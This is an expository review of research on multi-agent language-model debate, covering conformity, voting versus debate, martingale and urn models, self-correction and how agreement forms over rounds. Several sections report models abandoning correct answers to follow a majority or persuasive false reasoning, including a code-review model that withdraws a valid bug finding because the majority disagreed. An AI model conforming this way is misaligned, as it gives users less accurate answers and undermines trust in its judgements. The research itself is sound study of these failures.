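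Okawa also estimated each model's conformity from its changes between rounds in the task about men and women. DeepSeek V3 had the highest value, while the GPT models had negative values, meaning they tended to move away from the majority. These negative values are hard to reconcile with GPT-4.1 Nano's role as a leading example of amplified bias. Since the formula includes a property of the model, the rules alone don't produce agreement. Groups that mixed GPT-4.1, Llama and DeepSeek ended with a weaker shared bias than groups of three copies.

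### What the agents know about the group

In *Who Am I, and Who Else Is Here?*, El Kandoussi (2026) studied how knowledge of the other participants affects how agents talk. In 208 runs, models planned a food delivery app or a festival. The usual group had seven working models and an eighth that returned only error messages. Each agent's prompt gave its name and the names of the others, but no roles or instructions on how to behave. Two other models labelled 13,786 messages for agreement, leadership, technical content and other features.

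When each agent worked alone, no message received the agreement label. This is partly inevitable, since a lone agent has no other agent to agree with, but it does suggest that these models don't open every text with agreeing words out of habit.

El Kandoussi described each agent by how often its messages showed each of five features, then measured how similar these profiles were. A score of 1 means two agents showed the features in the same proportions. The average score was 0.56 when agents had neutral names such as "Agent-A" and 0.77 when they had their real model names. In groups made up of copies of one Llama model, it was 0.85.

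With real names, the agents wrote more technical content, and both agreement and leadership became less common, so the rise from 0.56 to 0.77 doesn't mean that they agreed more. Two agents that object in every message have identical profiles, while an agent that proposes plans and one that accepts them agree but have different profiles. El Kandoussi measured the agents' style and not their answers, so the result shows that changing names can alter how models talk, but not that it can produce consensus. The real names also revealed each model's maker and often its size, and the experiment can't separate these effects.

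### Changing one rule at a time

If the rules produce agreement, changing them should change how much agents agree. Wu, Li and Li (2025) tested this in *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* with logic puzzles in which knights always tell the truth, knaves always lie, and spies may do either. The agents had to work out each character's role from what the characters said. Each agent first proposed a full solution on its own. The agents then discussed one character at a time and could revise their answers after each discussion.

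Wu and colleagues varied six factors:

- the number of agents, three or four
- the mix of models
- whether agents could read one another's stated confidence
- whether the order of discussion was fixed or agreed by the agents
- whether they went through the characters once or twice
- the number of characters in the puzzle

The accuracy of the initial proposals was the strongest predictor of final accuracy. Larger teams did better, though the added fourth agent was the strongest model, so this may reflect its ability more than the team's size. Debates that began without a clear majority ended with higher accuracy but less agreement, other things being equal. Visible confidence, the order of discussion and a second pass had no statistically significant effect on either outcome. (Okawa also tested visible confidence, but describes its effect inconsistently.)

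These results count against the idea that any procedural detail can make agents converge. They are weaker evidence about the larger changes in the other experiments, because Wu and colleagues never changed the kind of decision the agents had to reach or hid some of the arguments from them. A second pass through the same arguments is a much smaller change than requiring consensus instead of a vote.

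The choice of model made a far larger difference than the minor rules did. When starting a round in a wrong majority, Gemini 2.5 Flash switched to the right answer 34.4% of the time and GPT-5 mini 30.0%. In one team, the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did so only 3.6% of the time. The rules alone can't explain a gap that large, but the model alone can't either, because Flash-Lite's correction rate changed significantly when it had different teammates.

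## The view that discussion only averages what the agents already believed

On this view, agents drift toward whatever answers they read, and over many questions they abandon about as many right answers as they correct wrong ones. An agent can therefore change its answer often without becoming any more likely to be right. A vote on the first answers would then do as well as a debate, with a fraction of the computation.

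In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) put the idea into mathematical form by proving that, under symmetric conditions, an agent's belief in the right answer is a martingale. A martingale is a quantity that may rise or fall at each step but whose expected next value equals its present value. A gambler's money in a fair game is an example, because each bet may win or lose money but the average change is zero.

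### The urn model

In the model, an agent's belief works like an urn of coloured balls, with one colour for each possible answer. To answer, the agent draws a ball at random and puts it back. After each round, it adds one ball of the matching colour for every answer it has read, its own included. (In the full model, the agent draws a set of probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution and picks an answer using those, but each answer's overall chance is the same as in the urn.)

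Let the urn hold *S* balls, with a share *p* of them standing for the right answer. The agent reads *n* answers, and *c* of them are right. Its new belief is

$$p' = \frac{pS + c}{S + n}.$$

Before the round, the expected value of *c* is the sum of the beliefs of the agents whose answers it reads. If those beliefs average *p*, the expected value of *c* is *np*, so

$$E[p'] = \frac{pS + np}{S + n} = p.$$

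Suppose three agents each start with an urn holding six balls for the right answer and four for the wrong one. If all three answer correctly, each urn then holds nine right balls out of 13, and belief in the right answer rises from 60% to 69%. If all three are wrong, it falls to 46%. The average over all possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, is exactly 60%.

The result depends on the beliefs averaging *p*. This holds for identical agents that all read one another, because they start with the same urn and add the same balls. It may not hold for agents in a row that read only their neighbours, because their urns soon differ.

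### An illustration of voting and copying

The theorem concerns one agent's chance of being right, but many debates end in a vote. In a hypothetical example, three agents independently answer a yes-or-no question, each with a 60% chance of being right. They can vote immediately, or they can copy one another, with a randomly chosen agent adopting another's answer at each step until all three agree.

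| Agents right at the start | Chance of this start | Chance that the vote is right | Chance that copying ends right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.6³ = 0.216 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432 | 1 | 2/3 |
| 1 | 3 × 0.6 × 0.4² = 0.288 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 0 | 0.4³ = 0.064 | 0 | 0 |

The vote is right with probability 0.216 + 0.432 = 0.648, or 64.8%. Copying ends on the right answer with probability 0.216 + 0.432 × 2/3 + 0.288 × 1/3 = 0.6, or 60%. The fractions are 2/3 and 1/3 because each of the three original answers is equally likely to take over. *Reality Inspired Voter Models* (2018) covers the general rule from physics that, under random copying, the chance that a group becomes unanimous on an answer equals the share of the group that held it at the start.

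Copying leaves each agent as accurate as before, but it reduces three opinions to one, so the group loses the 4.8 points gained by voting. With five agents, a vote would be right 68.3% of the time and copying 60%. Copying does better than voting if the agents are usually wrong. At 40% accuracy each, a vote among three would be right 35.2% of the time and copying 40%.

Agents in the urn model only partly copy each other, so they lose less accuracy. With six right balls and four wrong ones, one round of discussion lowers the accuracy of a three-agent vote from 64.8% to 64.6%.

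Copying also makes errors look more certain. Three independent agents are all wrong 6.4% of the time, but after copying, all three are wrong 40% of the time and agree on the same answer. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, found a milder version of this when five copies of Llama 3.1 8B debated 250 questions from MMLU-Pro. The agents were unanimous and wrong on 16.4% of questions after debate, compared with 2.4% when they answered independently. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) also reports more unanimous errors after debate and finds that the agents' votes become less independent over repeated rounds.

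### Votes compared with debates

Choi and colleagues compared the two methods using five copies of Qwen2.5-7B or Llama 3.1 8B. The table gives the percentage accuracy of a vote on the agents' first answers and of a vote after two rounds of debate in which every agent read all the others' answers.

| Test | Qwen, vote | Qwen, debate | Llama, vote | Llama, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 99.0 | 76.0 | 89.0 | 82.0 |
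| GSM8K (school maths) | 94.0 | 88.7 | 87.3 | 79.3 |
| Professional medicine | 79.4 | 80.5 | 82.0 | 78.7 |
| Formal logic | 54.0 | 55.6 | 51.6 | 52.4 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a continuation) | 80.3 | 80.3 | 69.3 | 67.7 |
| CommonsenseQA | 83.0 | 85.7 | 78.0 | 72.7 |
| HH-RLHF (choosing the better reply) | 48.7 | 49.7 | 49.7 | 52.3 |
| Average | 76.9 | 73.8 | 72.4 | 69.3 |

A single agent averaged 72.1% with Qwen and 62.0% with Llama, so a vote was enough to produce the whole gain from using several agents. Longer debates did worse, averaging 70.5% with Qwen and 67.6% with Llama after five rounds. But with Qwen, debate scored below the vote only because of the two maths tests. On the other five tests, it did at least as well as the vote and averaged 1.3 points higher.

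When three GPT-4 agents debated for one round, their accuracy on each of four tests rose or fell by at most one point. This fits the theory better than the small models' losses do, because a martingale implies no change in an agent's average accuracy, and the urn model predicts only a small loss for the vote.

Some of debate's earlier success may have come from the way researchers extracted answers from the text. With Du and colleagues' extraction method, Qwen's debates scored 75.3% on GSM8K, compared with 67.0% for the vote. When Choi and colleagues made each agent put its final answer in a fixed format, the debates scored 88.7% and the vote scored 94.0%.

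Whether a multi-agent system appears to help also depends on the baseline. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi re-examined nine published studies and found 123 comparisons in which a multi-agent system beat a single answer and the study also reported a baseline built from several independent answers. In 53 of them, the multi-agent system did no better than that second baseline. Most of the nine studies were sceptical audits, so the proportion may not hold for the field as a whole.

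Choi and colleagues also tested the martingale directly by tracking the average accuracy of individual agents, which stayed roughly level on most tests. On formal logic, however, Qwen's average fell from 49.4% in round one to 40.5% in round five. In arithmetic, a Qwen agent working alone got 81.4% right, but the agents' average in round one was 54.0%. If round one means the first exchange, as the numbering suggests, the largest change was a drop in accuracy before the tracking began, which the theorem does not predict.

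### Debating and checking one's own work

If peers' answers add nothing, an agent should do as well by checking its own work as by reading theirs. Bertalanič and Fortuna tested this in *The Cost of Consensus* with teams of ten copies of one model. The agents in each team answered a question, revised their answers twice and then voted. In debate, each agent received its own last answer and those of its nine peers, with shortened reasoning. In self-correction, it received only its own. In a further control, it received reasoning about unrelated problems.

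GSM-Hard consists of school maths problems with unusually large numbers, and MMLU-Hard covers subjects such as college physics and econometrics. The last two columns show the number of tokens the whole team used per problem, and the others show percentage accuracy.

| Test and model | One agent | Debate | Unrelated reasoning | Self-correction | Tokens, debate | Tokens, self-correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
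| GSM-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 25.6 | 58.8 | 63.2 | 61.0 | 18,240 | 5,396 |
| GSM-Hard, Ministral 3 8B | 24.7 | 20.7 | 31.3 | 48.3 | 23,816 | 10,707 |
| GSM-Hard, Llama 3.1 8B | 19.7 | 39.3 | 40.3 | 41.0 | 17,809 | 5,335 |
| MMLU-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 57.3 | 60.7 | 65.0 | 66.7 | 17,401 | 6,170 |
| MMLU-Hard, Ministral 3 8B | 53.7 | 62.0 | 65.3 | 65.3 | 28,631 | 12,831 |
| MMLU-Hard, Llama 3.1 8B | 46.0 | 45.0 | 43.7 | 47.7 | 18,723 | 7,009 |

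Debate scored below self-correction in every row and used 2.2 to 3.4 times as many tokens, mostly because each agent had to read so much text. Llama's deficits were small enough that they could be due to chance. Reasoning about unrelated problems led to higher scores than peers' reasoning in five of the six rows, although worked arithmetic from another problem may itself help.

Individual agents' scores help explain the result. On GSM-Hard, the average Qwen agent did slightly better after debate (56.1% correct) than after self-correction (54.0%). But the final vote added 7.0 points to the self-correcting agents' average and only 2.7 to the debaters', which put self-correction ahead. Llama showed the same reversal on both tests. The debaters gave the same answers more often, so the vote had fewer independent opinions to combine, as in the copying example.

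Self-correction raised the accuracy of Qwen agents from about 26% to 54% on GSM-Hard, although the urn model implies that expected accuracy should also stay constant when an agent reads only its own answers. The first prompt limited the agents to four lines of working, so a second attempt probably gave them room to redo the calculation, which the urn model doesn't account for.

In a small trial with Qwen3-8B, a model that reasons at length before answering, debate scored 90% on 100 MMLU-Hard questions, compared with 86% for a vote on the first answers and 87% for self-correction. On GSM-Hard, debate did slightly worse than both.

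### Where the symmetry fails

In the urn model, every answer adds one ball, however good the argument for it. Suppose right answers are easier to defend, so that agents add two balls for a right answer and one for a wrong one. With the same six right balls and four wrong ones, average belief rises from 60% to 64.4% after one round. If wrong answers are more persuasive, the average falls to 55.5%.

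*Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) adds this kind of judgement to the model and proves that belief in the correct answer drifts upward when agents' critiques favour the truth. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* reaches a similar result for agents that give more weight to confident peers, provided that more confident agents are more likely to be right. This condition is hard to meet. In *The Cost of Consensus*, 78% to 96% of the confidence ratings for first answers, depending on the model, were exactly 100 out of 100.

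*Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) treats the martingale theorem as compatible with proofs that debate can improve beliefs, because they rest on different assumptions. Unchanged average accuracy can't settle which assumptions describe real agents. In *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate* (2026), three copies of GLM-4.6 went from 76.0% to 75.5% on 200 questions. Debate overturned 6 of 152 correct majorities (4%) and corrected 5 of 48 wrong ones (10%). Accuracy barely changed, even though wrong majorities were more likely to change, because the panel started with many more correct ones. If the same rates applied to questions on which half the initial majorities were wrong, debate would raise accuracy by about three points, whereas a martingale would still predict no average change. These rates are uncertain because they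 are based on only 11 changes.

Some changes are also hard to describe as averaging, which keeps every opinion within the range the group started with. *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (2026) reports that the opinions of some model families move outside that range. In Du and colleagues' arithmetic example, three agents started with different wrong answers and all moved to the right one.

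Symmetry also fails when agents know different things. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proves that if all the agents receive the same prompt, their discussion can't contain more information about the answer than the prompt does. *The Reasoning Trap* (2026) makes a related argument about closed discussions. But this limit applies to evidence and has little bearing on calculation. The price of the jacket follows entirely from the question, yet agents B and C got it wrong. A peer who does the sum correctly can help them without adding any information in this technical sense.

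Agents with separate evidence have more to gain from discussion, if they share that evidence. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's test, five agents each held part of the evidence needed to choose among four candidates. They picked the right one 18.2% of the time after debating, compared with 7.7% when they voted without discussion. Guessing would have been right 25% of the time, and a single agent with all the evidence was right 92.5% of the time. In only 6% of cases, every agent mentioned all the evidence it held that not everyone had. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025) describes consistent failures on similar tasks and offers a benchmark of 65 such tasks. Later designs deliberately try to break the symmetry between right and wrong answers, for instance by giving right answers more influence.

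### What the argument implies about agreeing words

In the urn model, only the answer in a turn affects the next round. An agent that writes "Excellent point, I agree, the answer is £50" adds the same ball to its peers' urns as one that writes "£50". Polite words of agreement could therefore be frequent without adding any information about which answer is right.

However, as in Estornell and Liu's model, a repeated answer gains weight even if no agent has a new reason for it. A reader who counts each "I agree" as separate support will therefore overestimate the evidence.

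Choi and colleagues assumed that wording has no effect and did not test this by removing agreeing phrases. Other experiments show that groups can converge without such phrases. In *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?*, Tanaka (2026) had GPT-4o agents settle on a name for an object by exchanging labels, with no right answer. Groups of 24 with three possible labels reached agreement, but on different labels in different runs. When the labels were "Dog" and "Cat", the choice also varied in groups of eight, whereas groups of 800 consistently chose "Cat". Tanaka attributes the small groups' choices largely to chance and the large groups' to a weak bias that the exchange amplified.

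## The view that much of the convergence is justified revision

Tanaka's agents had no right answer to find, so one label was as good as another. When a question does have a single right answer, agents that start with different answers can agree on the right one only if some of them change. Two accountants who get different totals will compare their sums until they agree, and nobody takes the agreement as a sign that one of them was weak. On this view, the purpose of discussion is to let participants change their answers when they see better ones, so agreement alone doesn't show whether a debate failed.

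Whether the convergence is justified depends on which answers agents give up and which they adopt. Wynn and colleagues counted more harmful changes than beneficial ones, and the martingale theorem implies that gains and losses should cancel out. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* contains a more detailed count, with slightly more beneficial changes than harmful ones.

### Answers that change with no peers present

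To separate the influence of peers from the effect of being asked to reconsider, the researchers had five copies of GPT-4o answer 4,900 MMLU-Pro questions without contact with each other. The copies disagreed on 1,048 questions, of which 1,040 had complete records. That gave 5,200 cases, each pairing one copy with one disputed question.

Every case then went through three versions of a second round, all starting from the same first answer. In one version, the agent received only its own earlier answer and an instruction to reconsider. In another, it also received the other four agents' answers. In the third, it received their reasoning as well. None of the prompts mentioned a majority or asked for consensus.

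Agents that reconsidered alone changed 37.0% of their answers. They changed 46.9% when they saw their peers' answers and 50.6% when they also saw their peers' reasoning. Of the agents that changed after seeing peers' answers, 55% had also changed when alone, so a count of changed answers in an ordinary debate greatly overstates the influence of peers.

| What the agent did | Cases | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Wrong to wrong |
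|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed its answer when alone | 1,923 | 727 | 452 | 744 |
| Kept its answer alone, but adopted a peer's after seeing peers' answers | 960 | 349 | 295 | 316 |
| Kept its answer in both of those versions, but adopted a peer's after seeing reasoning too | 487 | 146 | 166 | 175 |

In another 1,687 cases, the agent never changed its answer, and 143 cases fit none of these descriptions. The 960 adoptions in the second row are 29.3% of the 3,277 cases in which the agent had kept its answer when alone.

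Corrections outnumbered new errors by 1.6 to 1 when agents reconsidered alone and by 1.2 to 1 when they adopted a peer's answer without reasons. Among agents that changed their answers only after seeing reasons, new errors were slightly more common than corrections. The lower rows exclude every agent that had already changed, so this result doesn't mean that reasons made agents worse. It does show that the agents most resistant to change needed more than a good argument to correct their errors.

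The 29.3% may include some changes that had nothing to do with peers, since an agent that kept its answer in one solitary attempt might have changed it in another. The researchers asked GPT-4o each question in GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, three times in the same words, and 22% of the pairs of responses differed. Wording also affected how often answers changed, with 16.7% changing after an instruction to "reconsider" and 8.8% after an instruction to answer again.

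### Corrections when a right answer was available

Among the agents that had kept their answers when alone, 1,466 started right and 1,811 started wrong. Of the right agents, 295 (about 20%) adopted a wrong answer, and of the wrong agents, 349 (about 19%) adopted the right one. This seems to show no preference for right answers. The raw counts of corrections and new errors can't show this on their own, because more agents started wrong than right.

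However, 891 of the wrong agents had no peer with the right answer to adopt it from. Of the 920 that had such a peer, 38% adopted the right answer. But this figure overstates the case for justified revision, because the right agents had more support. Three of the four peers shared the agent's answer in 52% of cases where the agent was right, but in only 29% of cases where the agent was wrong and had a right peer. Agents with that much support rarely change their answer, whether they are right or wrong.

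The researchers therefore compared agents with equal support. The table shows the percentage that adopted a wrong or right answer from a peer.

| Peers sharing the agent's answer | Right to wrong, answers only | Wrong to right, answers only | Right to wrong, with reasoning | Wrong to right, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.4 | 60.1 | 95.9 | 75.8 |
| One | 41.6 | 47.9 | 61.3 | 73.1 |
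| Two | 22.4 | 34.0 | 24.9 | 43.5 |
| Three | 6.3 | 18.9 | 6.5 | 14.8 |

They then averaged the rows, giving each level of support the same weight for both groups. With answers only, 33.1% of wrong agents adopted the right answer and 24.4% of right agents adopted a wrong one. With reasoning, the figures were 40.4% and 32.1%. The gap is more than eight points in both cases, which is larger than chance would explain.

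The bottom row is the easiest to interpret, because only one peer disagreed with the agent. A lone dissenter who gave no reasons won the agent over three times as often when the dissenter's answer was right as when it was wrong. The top row is much less encouraging. The comparison there is slightly unfair to the agents, since a move to any peer's wrong answer counts as an error but only a move to the right answer counts as a correction. Even so, of the 98 agents that were right and had no peer on their side, 94 gave up their answer after reading the others' reasoning.

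### How many peers were right

In a separate experiment, the researchers wrote the peers' answers themselves, using the answer key and including no reasons. They chose 250 questions that GPT-4o had answered wrongly and did not correct on its own, then varied how many of four peers gave the right answer.

GPT-4o's accuracy was 5.6% with no right peer, 14.0% with one, 61.2% with two and 89.2% with three. Comparing none with one gives the clearest test of whether a right answer helps, because three peers gave the same wrong answer in both conditions and only the fourth peer's answer changed. The later steps also changed which answer had the most support.

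With two right peers and two wrong ones, an agent that picked blindly between the sides would be right about 50% of the time, so the accuracy of 61.2% suggests that agents somewhat favored right answers. But accuracy changed much more when either side had a majority, which shows how strongly the outcome depended on the number of peers on each side. In the natural debates, only 11% of the wrong agents that had kept their answers when alone faced a majority with the right answer.

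### More right answers, but the same vote

Peers' reasoning improved individual answers. On the disputed questions, agents' accuracy was 36.9% at first, 42.2% after reconsidering alone, 44.5% after seeing peers' answers and 45.9% after also seeing their reasoning.

Exchanging reasoning did not make the group's majority vote more accurate than having the agents reconsider alone. Over all 4,900 questions, the majority vote was right 76.22% of the time on the first answers, and 77.35% of the time both after the agents reconsidered alone and after they exchanged reasoning. Compared with reconsidering alone, exchanging reasoning made 107 majority answers right and another 107 wrong, and it used 57% more tokens.

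Many corrections raise individual accuracy without changing which answer wins the vote. If four agents are right and the fifth joins them, average accuracy improves but the group's answer stays the same. An agent's revision may therefore be justified even if it doesn't improve the group's answer.

### Discouraging agents from changing

If corrections and errors come from the same willingness to change answers, discouraging change should reduce both. The researchers tested this by telling agents not to switch merely because others had chosen differently. An agent could change only if it found a concrete reason why its first answer was wrong or incomplete and the alternative was better.

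They used a statistical model to predict which agents would adopt a peer's answer, and gave the instruction to the 20% most likely to do so. In that group, harmful adoptions fell by 1.4 percentage points, beneficial ones by 2.1 and moves between wrong answers by 5.5. Accuracy fell by 0.8 points, well within the margin of error. Given one agent that adopted an answer and one that didn't, the statistical model rated the adopter as more likely to adopt 80% of the time. A version trained to predict harmful adoptions was right only 66% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

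The instruction worked much better when the researchers used the answer key to select agents that had started with the right answer. Among the 294 at highest risk, accuracy rose from 42.5% to 57.1%. But all of these agents should have kept their answers, so any instruction that discouraged change would have helped. A developer without the answer key can't select agents this way.

### Differences between models

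The researchers repeated the main experiment with five copies of DeepSeek-V4-Flash and five of Qwen3-Plus, on the same MMLU-Pro questions.

| | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disputed questions | 1,040 | 141 | 337 |
| Changed when alone | 37.0% | 11.9% | 74.1% |
| Of those that kept their answer alone, adopted a peer's | 29.3% | 21.9% | 38.7% |
| Corrections | 349 | 40 | 39 |
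| New errors | 295 | 39 | 37 |
| Wrong to wrong | 316 | 57 | 93 |

Qwen3-Plus changed its answer 47.8% of the time after seeing its peers' answers, and more often when it reconsidered alone. The researchers suggest that the peers' answers may have steadied a model that was very unstable when asked to reconsider. Without the solitary condition, the 47.8% would have looked like a high rate of conformity.

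For the two newer models, corrections and new errors were almost equal. These raw counts aren't adjusted for how often a right answer was available, so the models may still prefer right answers, as GPT-4o does, but the counts aren't evidence that they do.

### Agents that accept some opinions and reject others

Cau and Pansanella (2025), in *Selective agreement, not sycophancy*, argue that agents accept some opinions more often than others, whereas agents that simply accepted whatever they read would accept every opinion at about the same rate. Their agents discussed the Ship of Theseus, the puzzle of whether a ship is the same ship after its crew has replaced every part. They chose it because it has no accepted answer for a model to default to.

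A manuscript version of *Language-Driven Opinion Dynamics in Agent-Based Simulations with LLMs*, by Cau, Pansanella and colleagues, describes groups of 140 agents, all running on either Mistral 7B or Llama 3 8B. In the main condition, the agents started evenly spread over a seven-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The software repeatedly paired two agents at random. One argued for its opinion, and the other said whether it accepted, rejected or ignored the argument and could move one point along the scale. Each run had 30 rounds of 140 such meetings, and the researchers did ten runs of each condition.

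In some runs, the agents discussed the statement that the ship was the same, and in others the statement that it was completely different. In three of the four combinations of model and statement, most agents ended up agreeing with the statement. The exception was Llama with the "different" version, where the most common final opinion was "mildly disagree".

Mistral agents accepted an argument more than 60% of the time when the speaker agreed with the statement more strongly than they did, but as little as 20% of the time when the speaker agreed less. Llama agents showed the same tendency, but less strongly. Cau and colleagues conclude that the agents were selective rather than sycophantic.

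They also simulated agents that always accept. Unlike the real agents, most of these ended at "strongly disagree". This is weaker evidence than it seems. If the simulated agents also started evenly spread across the scale, always moving toward a random partner's opinion should not favour either end, so some other feature of the simulation must have produced the result.

Agreement can be selective without being justified, however. The Mistral groups came to agree that the ship was the same when given that statement, and that it was completely different when given the opposite one. They can't have been following the merits of the arguments in both cases. A bias toward whatever statement the prompt contains explains the pattern better, and some people would call that sycophancy toward the person who wrote the prompt. Cau and colleagues' first preprint, from February 2025, described similar results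 as "agreeableness and sycophancy".

A program that detects logical fallacies flagged about 20% of the agents' arguments, and in the evenly spread groups, agents changed their opinion after 54–71% of the flagged arguments. Without a matching figure for sound arguments, these numbers don't show that fallacies were especially persuasive. *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics* (2026) cites selective agreement as the small-scale mechanism behind convergence, but describes the evidence in this field as "largely qualitative".

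### How one right answer could improve a group

Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection*, give a theoretical reason to expect justified revision. They use Estornell and Liu's formula, in which each answer shifts weight toward the concepts it fits. Their proofs rest on five assumptions:

- The true concept, meaning the right way to understand the question, makes a right answer more likely than any other concept does.
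- The question itself is more probable under the true concept than under any other.
- No agent rules out any concept completely.
- Once the concept is fixed, the agents' answers are independent of one another.
- At least one of the first answers fits the true concept better than any other concept. Hu and colleagues call this the seed.

They prove that agents are more likely to be right in the next round if the current answers include such a seed. They also prove that the debate's final result is more likely to be right than a majority vote on the first answers.

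In the jacket example, a seed can reduce the harm that a round does to agent B without preventing it. Suppose that B, after reading the question, favours "the percentages cancel" over the right idea by 2 to 1, and that each answer is three times as likely under the idea it fits. After reading one answer of £48 and two of £50, B favours the wrong idea by 6 to 1. If all three answers had been £50, the odds would have been 54 to 1. Agent A's £48 therefore raises the probability that B gives to the right idea from about 2% to 14%, but this is still below the 33% that B gave it before reading any answers.

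The experiment with constructed peers fits this pattern, since one correct peer raised accuracy from 5.6% to only 14.0%. Debate can beat the vote only if the seed also prevails over the wrong answers around it. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* restates the theorem with "mild regularity conditions", which would have to exclude cases where the wrong answers prevail instead. In that paper's own method, a model consults a peer only when it gives its own answer a low probability or is otherwise uncertain while writing it.

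Independence is the hardest assumption to accept. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that it may fail if agents copy or refer to one another, or share strong biases. They consider it reasonable when agents write at the same time, but from the second round on, every agent has read the others' earlier answers. *Single LLM Debate, MoLaCE* (2025) concludes more cautiously from the same formula that varied answers can strengthen a correct idea, while correlated ones can entrench a shared misconception.

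### Whether the agents weighed the reasons

Agents can make more corrections than errors without considering anyone's reasons. If the majority is usually right, an agent that always joins it will usually improve. Shu (2026), in *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, found similar behaviour in a panel of seven models from different companies. The models judged whether pieces of code were correct, then saw one another's verdicts with short excerpts of reasoning and judged again. When a model changed its verdict and its peers had not been evenly split, it moved to the majority's side 96.3% of the time.

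Shu then removed parts of the exchange. On the 280 pieces of code that every condition covered, the panel was unanimous on 43.2% at first and on 93.9% after the models exchanged verdicts and reasoning. When they exchanged only verdicts, the panel was unanimous on 89.6%, so the reasoning added only 4.3 points. When each model looked again on its own, the panel was unanimous on 83.6%. Shu also showed the models random verdicts with stock justifications, and 89.5% of the changes followed the random majority.

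In one case, a model that had correctly found a bug changed its verdict because "The majority of reviewers correctly identified this as a correct implementation", which appeals to the vote rather than the code. But when the models disagreed, the majority was usually right. Among the 291 pieces of code that Shu followed through every round, the first vote was split on 176, and the majority was right on 160 of those. The 291 were easier than average because Shu had to drop any piece of code for which a model's response was unreadable.

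*Not All Flips Are Conformity* includes a more direct test of whether reasons matter. In 500 cases, the prompt presented the right answer as the model's own earlier answer, and a single peer then proposed a wrong one. The researchers varied what came with the wrong answer. The "empty reasoning" praised the answer as suitable without addressing the question, and the "specific false argument" gave a plausible but mistaken solution. The table shows how often each model adopted the wrong answer.

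| Peer's message | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 64.4% | 20.0% | 23.4% |
| Answer and a claim that it is correct | 64.8% | 23.8% | 37.8% |
| Answer and empty reasoning | 78.2% | 11.8% | 36.4% |
| Answer and a specific false argument | 87.0% | 37.2% | 54.4% |

These rates are higher than an ordinary debate would produce, because the researchers drew the cases from questions where GPT-4o had already shown signs of giving way. In 193 of the 500 cases, the wrong answer was also GPT-4o's original answer, so the table doesn't show that GPT-4o is more easily misled than the others.

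The comparisons within each column are more useful. GPT-4o adopted the wrong answer more often with empty reasoning than with a bare claim, as if the presence of an explanation were enough. This effect was much smaller in two other versions of the experiment. DeepSeek-V4-Flash adopted the wrong answer half as often with empty reasoning as with a bare claim, which suggests that the content of the explanation mattered. All three models were most likely to adopt the wrong answer when the peer gave a specific argument. The specific arguments were also longer than the empty ones, so length may account for part of that difference.

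## How early agreement sets in, and whether the words lead or follow

A model that opens a turn with "good point" writes those words before it discusses the point. The opening may push the rest of the turn toward agreement, in which case developers could change the course of a debate by changing a few words. But if the model was going to agree anyway, a different opening would only make the agreement harder to notice. How early the agreement comes also matters, because agents that agree after one exchange have had little chance to argue.

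### Ten rounds between two copies of a model

Simhi, Nikankin and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Forest for the Trees*, followed agreement turn by turn. They gave two copies of a model opposite starting opinions and had them spend ten rounds discussing a choice between two options. The choices had no right answer. One was whether the model should charge nothing or at least $200 an hour for solving world hunger. Others came from managers' dilemmas and from the survey questions where respondents from two countries differed most.

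Each copy's system prompt included a persona with instructions to lean toward one option. Both copies wrote at the same time and ended each turn with the letter A or B. The software removed the letter before passing the text on, so each copy read only the other's arguments. According to the prompt, it was "natural and good to revise based on strong arguments", but the copies were to keep their position if the arguments didn't convince them.

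The researchers analysed only conversations that began in disagreement. At the end, 18% of the Ministral 3 14B pairs still disagreed, along with 25% of the Qwen3.5-9B pairs and 61% of the Gemma 4 12B pairs. Copies of Gemma seldom changed their choice. Copies of Ministral changed theirs about two and a half times each on average, and in almost half of their conversations both copies changed in the same turn at least once, which makes a pair that disagrees swap sides and still disagree.

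### Why a constant rate produces an early slide

Simhi and colleagues describe these conversations with two rates. In each turn, a share *b* of the disagreeing pairs come to agree, and a share *a* of the agreeing pairs part again. For pairs that start in disagreement, the probability of agreement after *t* turns is

$$p(t) = \frac{b}{a+b}\left[1-(1-a-b)^t\right].$$

Suppose that in each turn, 30% of disagreeing pairs come to agree and 5% of agreeing pairs go back to disagreeing. If 100 pairs start out disagreeing, 30 agree after the first turn. In the second turn, 21 of the other 70 come to agree and one or two of the 30 go back to disagreeing, so about 50% now agree. Agreement reaches 62% after the third turn and levels off near 86%, where as many pairs start agreeing as stop.

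Almost three quarters of the eventual rise in agreement happens in the first three turns, although a disagreeing pair is no more likely to agree in an early turn than in a late one. Agreement grows fastest at the start because more pairs still disagree then. A fast early rise therefore doesn't by itself show that some special pressure, such as politeness toward a new partner, operates at the beginning.

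A better test is whether the share of remaining disagreements that end in each turn falls over time. But this share can fall even if no individual pair becomes more stubborn. Suppose half the pairs have a 50% chance of agreeing in any turn, the other half have a 10% chance, and pairs that agree never disagree again. The rate for the whole group is 30% in the first turn, 24% in the second and 19% in the third, because the pairs more likely to agree tend to drop out of the count earlier.

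The formula's curve missed the observed level of agreement by an average of 7.06 percentage points, compared with 12.22 for a flat line at the overall average. A version that also used the turn before last missed by 6.26. The flat line is easy to beat because every conversation starts with no agreement. The results fit constant rates reasonably well, but with an average error of seven points, they don't rule out extra pressure at the start that produces a moderate burst of early agreement.

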